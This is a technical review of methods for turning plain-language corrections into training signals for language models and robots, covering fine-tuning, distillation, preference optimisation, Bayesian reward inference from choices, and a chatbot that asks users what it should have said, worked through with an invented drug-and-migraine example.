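# Turning corrections in plain language into training signal for language models

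## What a correction says and what training can use

A language model continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. People often correct language models in ordinary sentences, saying that the date is wrong, the letter should be shorter, or the model should have asked first. Training procedures need input in specific forms, such as a text to imitate, a score, two answers with the better one marked, or a target probability for each token. For about a decade, researchers have been looking for ways to convert plain-language corrections into these forms.

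A model can read a correction and revise its answer within the same conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next person to ask gets the old answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tried to fix this by rewarding a model for every attempt in a conversation, both before and after the feedback. The second attempts improved, but the first attempts hardly did. Users want a good answer on the first try, so the correction has to become a training signal that changes the model's first attempt.

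An invented exchange serves as the example throughout. A user asks whether drug D helps migraine. The model answers, "Yes, drug D cures migraine." The user replies, "You should have said it cut migraine days in one trial, not that it cures migraine." The reply is a correction, a message in which someone, the corrector, says that an output was wrong or lacking. It is also counterfactual feedback, a correction in which the corrector states what the model should have output.

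### Five parts of a correction

A sensible human assistant would take at least five things from the user's reply, some stated and some guessed. The user states two outright. The word "cures" is wrong, and the sentence should instead use a weaker verb and mention the evidence, by saying that the drug cut migraine days in one trial.

The user does not say which parts of the answer can stay. Presumably the "Yes" and the brevity can. A new answer that opened with three sentences of medical disclaimers would follow the correction as worded but also change things the user had not objected to.

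A correction also has a scope, the set of future requests it should apply to. It might cover only this question about this drug, every drug with a single trial behind it, or every claim worded more strongly than its evidence supports. If the scope is too narrow, the model will make the same mistake about drug E, and if it is too wide, the model will no longer write even that antibiotics cure bacterial infections. *LLF-Bench* (2023), a test suite for agents that learn from verbal feedback, separates comments on past actions from suggestions for future ones. "You should have said" is a comment on the past, so training has to turn it into an instruction for the future, and someone has to decide which requests that instruction covers.

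The fifth part is the user's reason for the correction and how serious they think the error is. The user may think one trial is weak evidence, or may object that the trial counted migraine days and didn't test for a cure, which would be just as true of ten such trials. The two reasons lead to different scopes. We also can't tell from the sentence how serious the user thinks the error is. They may regard "cures" as a sloppy word or as an error that could make a patient drop another medicine.

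The following sections check each conversion against five parts of a correction: where the fault is, what should replace it, what can stay, how widely the correction applies, and the reason for it, including how much that reason matters.

Education researchers have long made similar divisions. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an opinion piece, applies that work to language models. It sorts the content of feedback into four areas: how the learner did, what the target performance looks like, what to do on the next attempt, and background information. It also lists ten ways feedback can vary, including its level of detail, criteria and style. None of the ten is scope. The omission does little harm in a classroom, because pupils usually work out the scope themselves. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a student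 who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. The teacher can mark the sum wrong, write down 35, or point out that the student forgot to carry the ten. If the student understands the remark about carrying, it can fix a whole class of sums, whereas writing 35 fixes only one.

Corrections differ in how many of the five parts they supply. A bare complaint supplies almost none. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) separates users who only point out that the model was wrong from users who add information about the error or how to fix it. A critique, which in this report always consists of words, locates the fault and often gives a reason. In reinforcement learning, "critique" can also mean a bare score for an episode, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Counterfactual feedback supplies the replacement, and in a direct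 edit the corrector rewrites the answer.

| Form | Example | Fault | Replacement | What may stay | Scope | Reason and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare complaint | "That's wrong." | no | no | no | no | no |
| Critique | "'Cures' claims more than one trial can show." | yes | hinted | by silence | hinted, through the reason | reason, seldom weight |
| Counterfactual feedback | "You should have said it cut migraine days in one trial." | yes, by contrast | yes | by silence | no | only if the corrector adds them |
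| Direct edit | The user rewrites the answer. | yes | word for word | word for word | no | no |

The direct edit looks like the best of the four for training because it is already a finished text. Its weakness, in the last column, is that an edit alone doesn't show why it was made. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a collection in which people edited model answers after receiving written feedback on them. Some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed, and the collection doesn't record which comments each editor used. *HelpSteer3* therefore had to rely on the short summaries of changes that editors wrote alongside their edits.

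*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the form of a correction matters to a learner in an idealised case. The learner has to find a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps, with $|S|$ candidates for each step. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the number of attempts in a row that can each still have a surprising reward, given the feedback on the earlier ones. If the feedback gives only whether the whole chain is right, the difficulty is of the order of $|S|^L$, because the learner has to try whole chains. If it also gives the position of the first wrong step, the order falls to $|S| \times L$, because the learner can fix one step at a time by trial and error. If it gives the right step for that position as well, the order is $L$. If it gives the complete chain, the difficulty is constant. For ten candidates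 and five steps, the orders are 100,000, 50, 5 and 1.

The proof generously assumes that the feedback is unbiased, that the learner interprets it correctly, and that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. It also assumes exactly one right chain, whereas the migraine question has many acceptable answers. The learner keeps the feedback in view as text and its weights don't change, so the ranking applies to corrections before anyone converts them into training signal. A developer who records the user's sentence about drug D as "wrong" has moved from the third case back to the first.

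### The signals that training accepts

The oldest and plainest signal is a text to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning the developer takes a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and changes the weights so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to the target token at position $t$. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so less likely tokens add more to the loss.

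In the migraine case, somebody must first write a corrected answer to use as the target, because fine-tuning on the user's own sentence would train the model to produce complaints about medical answers. Suppose the target is "In one trial, drug D cut the number of migraine days." The loss includes every word of this sentence and gives the words "drug D", which were never wrong, the same weight as "cut". The loss has no term for the old answer, so "cures" loses probability only where that word competes with a word of the target.

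Distillation puts a whole distribution where fine-tuning has a single right token. One model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the developer trains another, the student, to match it. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} P(u) \log \frac{P(u)}{Q(u)},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $u$ runs through its tokens, and $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions over the next token. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it changes when they trade places. Take a student that, after the words "Drug D", gives "cures" a probability of 0.8 and "cut" 0.2, and a teacher that gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With the teacher as $P$ (forward KL) the divergence is 1.34. With the student as $P$ (reverse KL) it is 1.91.

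*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains how the choice between forward and reverse KL affects the student. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher, so the student spreads its probability over everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but not for missing good continuations that it never tries. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes that reverse KL also becomes infinite if the student gives some probability to a token that has none under the teacher. Fine-tuning is a limiting case of forward KL. When the teacher puts all its probability on one token, the sum reduces to the single term $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

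In on-policy distillation the texts on which the two models meet come from the student itself. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and over answers $y$ that the student samples, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. In effect, every token of the student's answer receives its own reward, which makes this objective attractive for training on corrections. The self-distillation methods of 2026 don't need a separate teacher model, because they use the same model with the correction in its prompt.

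A scalar reward is much sparser. It is one number $r(x, y)$ for a whole answer, perhaps 0 for "Yes, drug D cures migraine" and 1 for something better. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its answers earn more on average, usually with a leash:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

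The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from it. The KL term here compares distributions over whole answers.

Song and colleagues estimate that a right-or-wrong reward carries a single bit of information per attempt. If the model never finds a good answer by itself, that bit is always the same and provides no training signal. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) raises two more problems. Much real feedback contains both praise and objections, and a single number blends them. Rewards also come more easily on simple tasks than on hard ones, which biases learning across tasks.

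People find it hard to give consistent numbers and easier to choose between two answers, and this is where the preference pair comes in: two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the better one. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If $y_w$ scores 2 points higher than $y_l$, that probability is about 88 percent. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add an output that gives a single score, and train it to make the recorded choices as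 probable as possible.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that best solves the leashed objective above has a known form: it is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a Bradley–Terry difference that last term cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

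$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The average runs over the recorded pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that the model in training implies for them. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, more strongly when $s_l$ is higher than $s_w$.

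A preference pair can therefore include what to avoid, which fine-tuning leaves out. When a user corrects an answer, that answer can serve as the rejected one. But the label applies to whole answers. If the better answer is also longer, or has dropped the "Yes", the pair doesn't show which difference mattered to the user. Borges and colleagues point out more generally that "A is better than B" conveys little about how good either answer is or how to improve them.

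### How much of the wording survives

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), ranks training methods by how much of the feedback's language they preserve, and calls this ranking a compression spectrum. Feedback-conditioned modelling preserves the most, since each training example contains the request, the full critique and the revised answer. Self-improvement comes next. The model generates many candidates, and the developer fine-tunes it on those selected using the feedback. Process supervision is third. Annotators assess every reasoning step, but training uses only a score for each step. Preference shaping, which includes DPO, preserves the least, because it reduces a whole comparison to one scalar.

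The order is useful, and the survey's description of its taxonomy as an organising lens is about right. But the order ranks methods by how much language they keep, and the five parts of a correction are not lost in the same order as the words. Step scores contain no language but preserve the location of the fault, and Tayal and colleagues report that they work substantially better than a score for the final outcome. Self-improvement, the next level up, trains on complete texts but may reduce the feedback to a decision to keep or discard. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which uses feedback to refine an answer and then fine-tunes on the refinement, is in the top group even though the critique is gone by the time training starts. A preference pair is at the very bottom of the spectrum, yet it marks the fault and its replacement rather exactly when its two answers differ only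 in the claim about the cure.

A method that keeps every word of a correction can still lose its meaning. A developer could put the user's whole sentence about drug D into the training data and get back a model that attaches "in one trial" to every medicine it mentions. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model shown critiques during training may learn to follow any critique, including a mistaken one. Feedback doesn't reliably help people either. In one large analysis that Borges and colleagues cite, it made performance worse in 38 percent of cases.

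## Corrections as choices among alternatives, 2015–2022

People often correct robots by hand. Someone who dislikes how a robot arm carries a cup can push the arm or guide it along a better path. A push contains no words, so robotics researchers had to infer what a person wants from their actions. They came to treat a correction as a choice and to ask which alternatives the person had passed up. The same reasoning applies to a correction in words, such as "You should have said it cut migraine days in one trial."

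### A push as evidence

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and a person sitting there pushes the arm down because it is uncomfortably high. Under the most common kind of controller, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes a similar point about shared control, in which the person and the robot take turns leading. The person can briefly correct the motion, but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same. A language model has the same defect if it revises its answer in one conversation and repeats the mistake in the next.

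Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. They assume that the person has a reward function in mind, which gives a score to every trajectory, the path of the arm from start to finish:

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\Phi(\xi)$ lists its measurable features, such as closeness to the table and the tilt of the cup. The weights the person puts on these features are $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot has only an estimate, $\hat\theta$. The arm follows the path that scores best under the estimate, so a push from the person is a sign that the estimate is wrong.

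The software handles a push in three steps. It first turns the push, a force at one instant, into a complete trajectory by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It takes this bent path, $\xi_h$, to be the one the person intended. It then compares the features of $\xi_h$ with those of the planned path $\xi_r$ and moves the weights by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

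If closeness to the table is 0.3 on the planned path and 0.5 on the bent one, and $\eta$ is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The software then plans a new path with the new weights, so an arm that someone has pushed toward one table will also keep closer to a second table later on its path.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues had used almost the same update on whole trajectories in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016). Their robot proposes a trajectory, the user supplies a slightly better one, and the software shifts its weights toward the features of the better one before the next round. The user can click on the first trajectory in a ranked list that is better than the top one, move the real arm at one point of its path, or drag that point in a simulator. Users don't have to demonstrate the ideal path, which is hard with a seven-jointed arm.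 In a study with seven users, people gave about five corrections per task before they were satisfied, which took five and a half minutes on average in the grocery-checkout setting.

In both systems, the list of features determines how widely a correction applies. Jain and colleagues describe objects by properties such as "fragile", "liquid" and "electronic", and learn weights for pairs of properties. A correction about carrying water over a laptop therefore changes how the robot carries any liquid near any electronic device. On tasks with new objects or new surroundings, a robot trained on similar tasks started with better trajectories than one without that training, though it did less well when both were new. Engineers chose the properties in advance, and if they had left out "electronic", no number of corrections about laptops could have taught the robot that a tablet needs care because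 it is electronic.

Losey and colleagues tested their update with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high, or over a laptop. With the learning software, participants pushed less hard and for less time than with the springy controller. Their average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't find it any more predictable. The researchers had picked the true weights and shown participants the path to aim for, so the study tested whether pushes can convey a given goal, which is easier than finding out what somebody privately wants.

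Someone who pushes a cup toward the table may also tip it by accident, and the update then raises the weight on tipping. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that had changed most. In a simulation where the corrector kept pulling the cup toward their own body by mistake, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. The results of a study with twelve people were less clear. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, the restricted update ended with weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, it protected the tilt weight from accidental changes but learned the height weight less well. Participants used about the same force and time to make corrections under either rule.

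Corrections in text have the same difficulty, since a user's replacement sentence usually changes more than the user objected to. In the answer about drug D, a rule that credits only the biggest change could easily credit the change in length. The rule works well enough for a robot because engineers have chosen a few features and put them on a common scale.

### Choice sets and groundings

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put pushes, demonstrations, comparisons, instructions and switching the robot off into one framework. They suggest that in each case the person picks an option $c^*$ from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$ of things they could have done. A grounding function $\psi$ maps every option to the behaviour it stands for. This is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, so the sentence "Do not go over the water" has no score until somebody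 specifies which trajectories it stands for. With the off switch, the person can press it or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the rest of the planned path. Someone who presses the switch has therefore compared two trajectories, even if they didn't mean to teach the robot anything.

The framework assumes that people choose well but not perfectly. When each option stands for a single trajectory, the probability of choosing $c^*$ is

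$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option (it is a different quantity from the $\beta$ in DPO). At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the option with the highest reward. If an option stands for several trajectories, their average reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

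Learning from the choice is then a matter of Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*, \mathcal{C}) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r).$$

Each candidate reward function $r$ starts with a prior probability $P(r)$. The learner multiplies this by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to one. A candidate's probability rises when the person's choice has a high reward under it compared with the alternatives. Because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes all the alternatives, the same correction can support different reward functions when the choice set changes.

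Jeon and colleagues have separate entries for corrections, improvements and language. The user's reply about drug D could go under any of the three.

| Entry | Choice set | Grounding | The migraine reply under this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Every way the person could have moved the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point | The user preferred this change to any other change they could have made |
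| Improvement | The robot's path and the better path | Each path stands for itself | The user prefers the corrected answer to the original |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All paths consistent with the instruction, equally likely | The user preferred this sentence to others they might have written |

An improvement is a comparison and gives the least information. A correction under the first entry is evidence against the original and all the other changes the person could have made. Part of that entry's grounding has no obvious counterpart in text. A bent path keeps its end points and changes smoothly between them, but there is no standard way to adjust the rest of a paragraph around one new word.

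Under the language entry, what the person didn't say is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, so the robot shouldn't interpret "Do not go into the water" as a request to stay still, even though staying still would comply. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. In the migraine case, a user who wanted no answer could have written the shorter "Don't give medical advice", so the longer sentence they wrote is mild evidence that they wanted one.

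The framework covers even a bare complaint. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people punished a robot for doing worse than they had expected, so they ground a punishment in the behaviour the person expected, which the robot may never see. Counterfactual feedback such as "You should have said X" names that behaviour, so the learner does not have to guess it.

### The migraine reply, worked through

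A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice set. Let $y_0$ be the original answer, "Yes, drug D cures migraine", let $y_1$ be the corrected answer about one trial, and let $y_2$ be a refusal to answer. Suppose the developer considers only two accounts of what the user cares about. Hypothesis A is "be accurate", and hypothesis B is "be cautious". They assign these rewards:

| | $y_0$ (original) | $y_1$ (corrected) | $y_2$ (refusal) |
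|---|---|---|---|
| A, "be accurate" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, "be cautious" | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both hypotheses have a prior of 0.50, $\beta$ is 1, and the user has asked for $y_1$.

If the choice set contains only $y_0$ and $y_1$, the probability of the user's choice is $e^2/(e^0 + e^2) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88$ under both A and B. The probability of hypothesis A therefore stays at 0.50, no matter how many users send the same correction.

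If the refusal was also an option, the two hypotheses come apart:

$$P(y_1 \mid A) = \frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^2 + e^0} = 0.79, \qquad P(y_1 \mid B) = \frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^2 + e^3} = 0.26.$$

A cautious user would probably have asked for the refusal. This user didn't, so the developer's probability for hypothesis A rises to $0.79/(0.79 + 0.26)$, or about 0.75, even though the refusal appears nowhere in the exchange.

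A preference pair records that $y_1$ is better than $y_0$ but leaves out $y_2$, so a developer who stores the exchange as a pair discards this evidence. Information is also missing in the gridworld that Jeon and colleagues use as an illustration, a small board with a rug and a goal square. A correction there shows that the person dislikes the rug but not how much they value the goal, because every available path ends at the goal. Similarly, when every alternative response answers the question, a correction can't show whether the model should have answered at all.

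But the figure of 0.75 is right only if the user considered a refusal and rejected it. If a refusal never occurred to them, they chose between two answers, and the correct figure is 0.50. A developer who thinks the user was equally likely to have considered a refusal or not, under either hypothesis, should arrive at about 0.59. The error grows with repeated corrections. If three users send this correction and the developer wrongly assumes that all three considered a refusal, the probability of A rises to about 0.97, because each correction enters Bayes' rule as fresh evidence.

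The result also depends on $\beta$. With the refusal included, A ends at 0.63 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and at 0.89 if $\beta$ is 2. A developer can't tell from the user's sentence what $\beta$ is or whether the user considered the refusal. The developer could avoid the second problem by showing the user all three answers and asking for a choice, which makes the choice set explicit. But the user would then have to read three answers, when they had volunteered only one sentence.

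### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. An observer who assumes the shopper also considered the cheap pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrappers and high prices.

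Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from assuming a wrong choice set in four simulated grids, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to them. The learner then inferred the person's reward function twice, once using the person's real choice set and once using a wrong one. *Regret* is the reward a robot loses by acting on the second inference instead of the first. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the learner closer to the true reward function by chance. The experiment had 24 cases for each kind of error.

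| Assumed choice set, compared with the real one | Could the person pick the best option? | Usual effect on the learner's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | yes | too high | 0.04 |
| Too large | yes | too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | yes | too high | −0.001 |
| Too large | no | too low | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | no | no clear direction | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the real set and the assumed set turns one kind of error into the other. The large mean in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. This happens when all the routes open to the person are bad, the person picks the least bad, and the learner believes they passed over much better ones. The learner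 then concludes that the person likes long routes through lava, when they actually dislike them.

For the migraine reply, suppose the developer includes a refusal that the user never considered. If the user cares about accuracy, $y_1$ was the best option anyway, and the mistake happens to move the developer toward the truth. If the user is cautious and would have preferred a refusal had it occurred to them, the mistake moves the developer away from the truth. The mean regrets for sets that are too large, −0.04 and 0.23, fit this pattern, but the effect on confidence doesn't. In the grids, too large a set usually left the learner less certain than it should have been, whereas here it raises A from 0.50 to 0.75 because A and B disagree so sharply about the refusal. An extra option on which they agreed would have had no such effect, so the number of options alone doesn't predict the direction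 of the error.

Freedman and colleagues suggest leaning toward a large assumed choice set, because that makes the disastrous kind of error rarer. They drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the one test with a human-like bias, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The learner's assumed set also included a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. This one extra route produced a poor inference, with a regret of 0.67. The bias has a close parallel in conversation, where someone who asks a question is probably thinking about answers and not refusals.

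Unlike a demonstration, a correction comes with a record of the original output, so the developer knows at least one option the user rejected. If the assumed set includes that output and the user does consider the fix better, the fix can't be the worst option in the set. This protects against the most extreme disasters, which require the fix to be the worst.

### People who name the nearest fix

The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who is satisfied with an average reward within a certain distance of the best available, and a lower $\beta$ represents someone who settles for less. But in the formula, the probability of a choice depends only on its reward, so two equally good options are equally likely. A user who corrects an answer also considers effort, and may name the smallest change that makes the answer acceptable even if a complete rewrite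 would be much better.

Jain and colleagues designed their method for such users. They assume only that a correction closes, on average, some fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best possible trajectory. If the proposal deserves 2 points out of 10, the best possible trajectory 10, and the correction 4, then $\alpha$ is 0.25. When corrections meet this assumption, the upper bound on the robot's average shortfall after $T$ corrections is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Small corrections therefore still bring the average shortfall toward zero, but more slowly. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, reaching the same bound takes sixteen times as many corrections as it would with perfect ones.

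Jain and colleagues also compared their method with a version of an older algorithm that treats every correction as the ideal trajectory. They scored each method by the expert rating of its top-ranked trajectory, as a fraction of the best rating available. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, the method that treated corrections only as improvements scored 0.89 on grocery tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. The one that treated them as ideal scored 0.45 and 0.54, and on grocery tasks it did worse than a planner with hand-written rules. Jain and colleagues attributed its poor performance to the contradictory examples that accumulate when a learner treats a series of partial fixes as ideals. The two algorithms also differ in how they train, so the gap may not be due entirely to how they interpret corrections. The interface also asked for small improvements, so the assumption that corrections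 are only improvements was true by design.

The result nevertheless favours the preference pair, which looked wasteful in the migraine calculation. Training on the pair assumes only that $y_1$ is better than $y_0$. Fine-tuning on $y_1$ treats it as the answer to imitate, but a user who typed the quickest acceptable fix may not have meant it as a model answer.

The formula can also account for the user's effort. Losey and colleagues start from a model in which the person chooses an intended path with a high reward but incurs a penalty for departing from the robot's plan. In the migraine example, suppose that asking for a refusal carries a penalty of 2, because it discards the answer, and that asking for $y_1$ carries none. With the refusal in the choice set, A then rises only to 0.57, not to 0.75. A cautious user might well have settled for $y_1$ to save trouble, so naming it is only weak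 evidence of what they would have liked best.

The practical algorithm that Losey and colleagues derive loses this refinement. To work in real time, it replaces the sum over all possible trajectories with an approximation around the robot's own plan. The penalty then has no influence on the estimated weights, leaving only the difference between the corrected path and the original, as in the method of Jain and colleagues. The full sum is even less practical for text, since there are far too many possible answers of even twenty words to list.

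### What the wording adds

These calculations use the user's sentence only to identify $y_1$. But people can ask for the same thing in different words, and their choice of words is informative too. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. The booking alone could mean that the customer likes JetBlue or likes paying more, but the wording suggests that the airline is what matters to them.

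Their model treats each utterance $u$ as a mixture of two purposes:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \mathcal{M}) = m\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, \mathcal{M}) + (1 - m)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the customer's tastes and $\mathcal{M}$ for the flights on offer. The first term describes a speaker who only wants the right flight booked now, and the second describes one who is explaining their tastes for future use. The weight $m$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Lin and colleagues fixed it at one half. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer from an utterance the tastes that would have made someone likely to say it.

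Pairs of online workers produced 2,568 utterances by playing a flight-booking game. One player, the customer, received a hidden set of weights on eight flight features and told the other, the assistant, in their own words which of three flights to book. The pair earned more if the assistant could later pick the right flight without asking, which gave the customer a reason to say things that would help with later choices. Lin and colleagues then tested how often the inferred preferences led to the right flight in new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time.

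A model that used only the flight the customer had asked for was right 52.8 percent of the time. A model that used only what the customer's words revealed about their tastes was right 57.8 percent of the time, and a model that used both reached 59.1 percent. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest gives about 60 percent. The evaluation used the 91 games in which the human players had understood each other best, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary conversation.

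Using the flight-only model is like using a user's sentence to produce a corrected answer, training on that answer, and discarding the sentence. In this game, the flight-only model scored about six percentage points lower than the model that used both the words and the bookings. The words helped most early on. People tend to repeat the one or two features they care about most, so later utterances added less, while each new booking still gave some evidence about all eight features. A developer with one correction from each of many users is in that early stage, when the wording helps most.

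*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports similar success with free-form comments from people. One approach it tests estimates whether a comment is positive or negative about particular features, and another uses a neural network to map comments and their context directly to rewards. All the methods learned from live interaction with people. A "pragmatic" version of the first approach, which also uses what a comment implies, did best and came close to human performance. The neural network beat a purely literal version of the first approach on the stored comments, but only tied with it when each system learned live from individual people.

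It is still hard to tell from the wording of a remark how widely it applies. When someone says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", Lin and colleagues ask whether that person likes JetBlue in general or is just pointing at a flight that happens to be the only JetBlue one. A rule that used the right answers to choose the better of the two single-purpose models in every round would have scored 62.9 percent. Knowing which kind of remark the user made would therefore help, though no method in the study could tell. The phrase "in one trial" in the migraine reply is ambiguous in the same way. The user may want the evidence mentioned for every drug, or may simply have been describing the right answer for this one.

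The flight model could express both readings because its designers had listed eight features and given each a weight. In the migraine example, someone likewise had to write down hypotheses A and B and their rewards. An open-ended language model comes with no such list of everything a user might care about, so a developer has to supply one before Bayes' rule can be applied.

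## Refining an output from human feedback and imitating the result, 2019–2024

A developer can ask users for a better answer and train on the reply, which avoids having to list everything they might care about. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, used this method in a chatbot that made small talk with crowdworkers. When a user seemed unhappy with its last message, the chatbot wrote, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?"

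The chatbot classified the tone of the user's latest message to decide when to ask what it should have said. This worked much better than asking whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say, because recognizing a complaint such as "What are you talking about?" is easier than predicting a mistake. Each reply was paired with the conversation before the bad message and became a training example without anyone cleaning or checking it.

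In a sample of 200 replies, 53 percent were lines the bot could have used word for word. Another 24.5 percent had a usable line inside a longer sentence, such as "you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?" Instructions, such as telling the bot to answer the question about having children, made up 14.5 percent, and the remaining 8 percent offered several options.

Hancock and colleagues could train on all of these because their bot selected its replies instead of composing them. It ranked 127,712 lines from conversations between people and sent the one with the highest score. The same network was also trained to predict the user's feedback, with a special token to separate this from its main task of predicting the next line. Feedback that began "you should have said" could therefore change how the network scored other lines, but the bot could never send it.

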